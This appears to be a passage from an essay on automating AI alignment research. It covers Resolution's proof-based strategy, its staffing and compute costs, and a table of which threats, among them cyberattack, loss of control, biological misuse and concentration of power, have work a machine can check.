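In the example, cutting the checking time from five days to one raises output fivefold, whether the field covers one threat or five. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, has built its strategy around better checks. Its founders, who write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", argue that theory allows more automation because it provides a second way to screen out false progress. A proof can expose a bad idea before anyone runs an experiment, and an experiment can show that a proof doesn't apply to real systems.

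Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, can do part of this very quickly. Formalizing and checking the proof of the Navier–Stokes result took 17 hours. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original claim. Resolution also expects its proofs to describe simplified systems, so even a correct proof would need experiments to support it. Its founders aren't confident that automation will work in time, and they say that current models are worse than the best researchers at deciding which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Two of the founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

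Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, partly because of the costs of automation. AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with groups that have weak security, and running many agents takes engineers and a lot of computing power. A large organisation can pay for security, engineers and computing power once and use them for several lines of research. Theoretical research used to need little more than a salary, so automation may add a fixed cost.

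That cost may be avoidable for some work. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, teams running a small open model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks at equal cost, so a small group may not need the newest models when a program can score the results. Where the cost is unavoidable, it is a better argument for having few organisations than for covering few threats, because secure computers and engineers who know how to run thousands of agents would be just as useful for work on cyberattacks as for work on alignment.

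### Which threats have work that is cheap to check

No threat type consists entirely of work that a machine can check. The table is a rough attempt to separate the parts.

| Threat type | A machine can check | People or the outside world must check |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Whether an attack works on a test system and whether a repair stops it | Whether hospitals and companies install the repair |
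| Loss of control | Formal proofs and scores on known faults | Whether a proof's assumptions hold for a real model, and whether it has faults that nobody has thought to test |
| Biological misuse | Whether a model refuses a set of dangerous requests | Whether the model helps a beginner in a laboratory |
| Concentration of power | Whether a model refuses to help with some abuses | Whether courts, armies and legislatures would resist an attempt to take power |

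Cyber defence probably has the most work in the middle column and concentration of power the least. If funders judge progress by the number of results, cheap agents could draw the field towards cyber defence and known faults in models, even if other problems matter more. A small field could leave much of the easily checked work to agents and a few supervisors, and assign most of its experienced people to questions that only people can judge.

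Some checks are also slow, whether people or agents run them. Chen and colleagues warn that harder alignment failures may appear only after a model has been working for days, so agents could test far fewer ideas than they did with 30-minute training runs. The trial of AI assistance for beginners in biology took eight weeks, and adding agents would not have made the cells grow faster.
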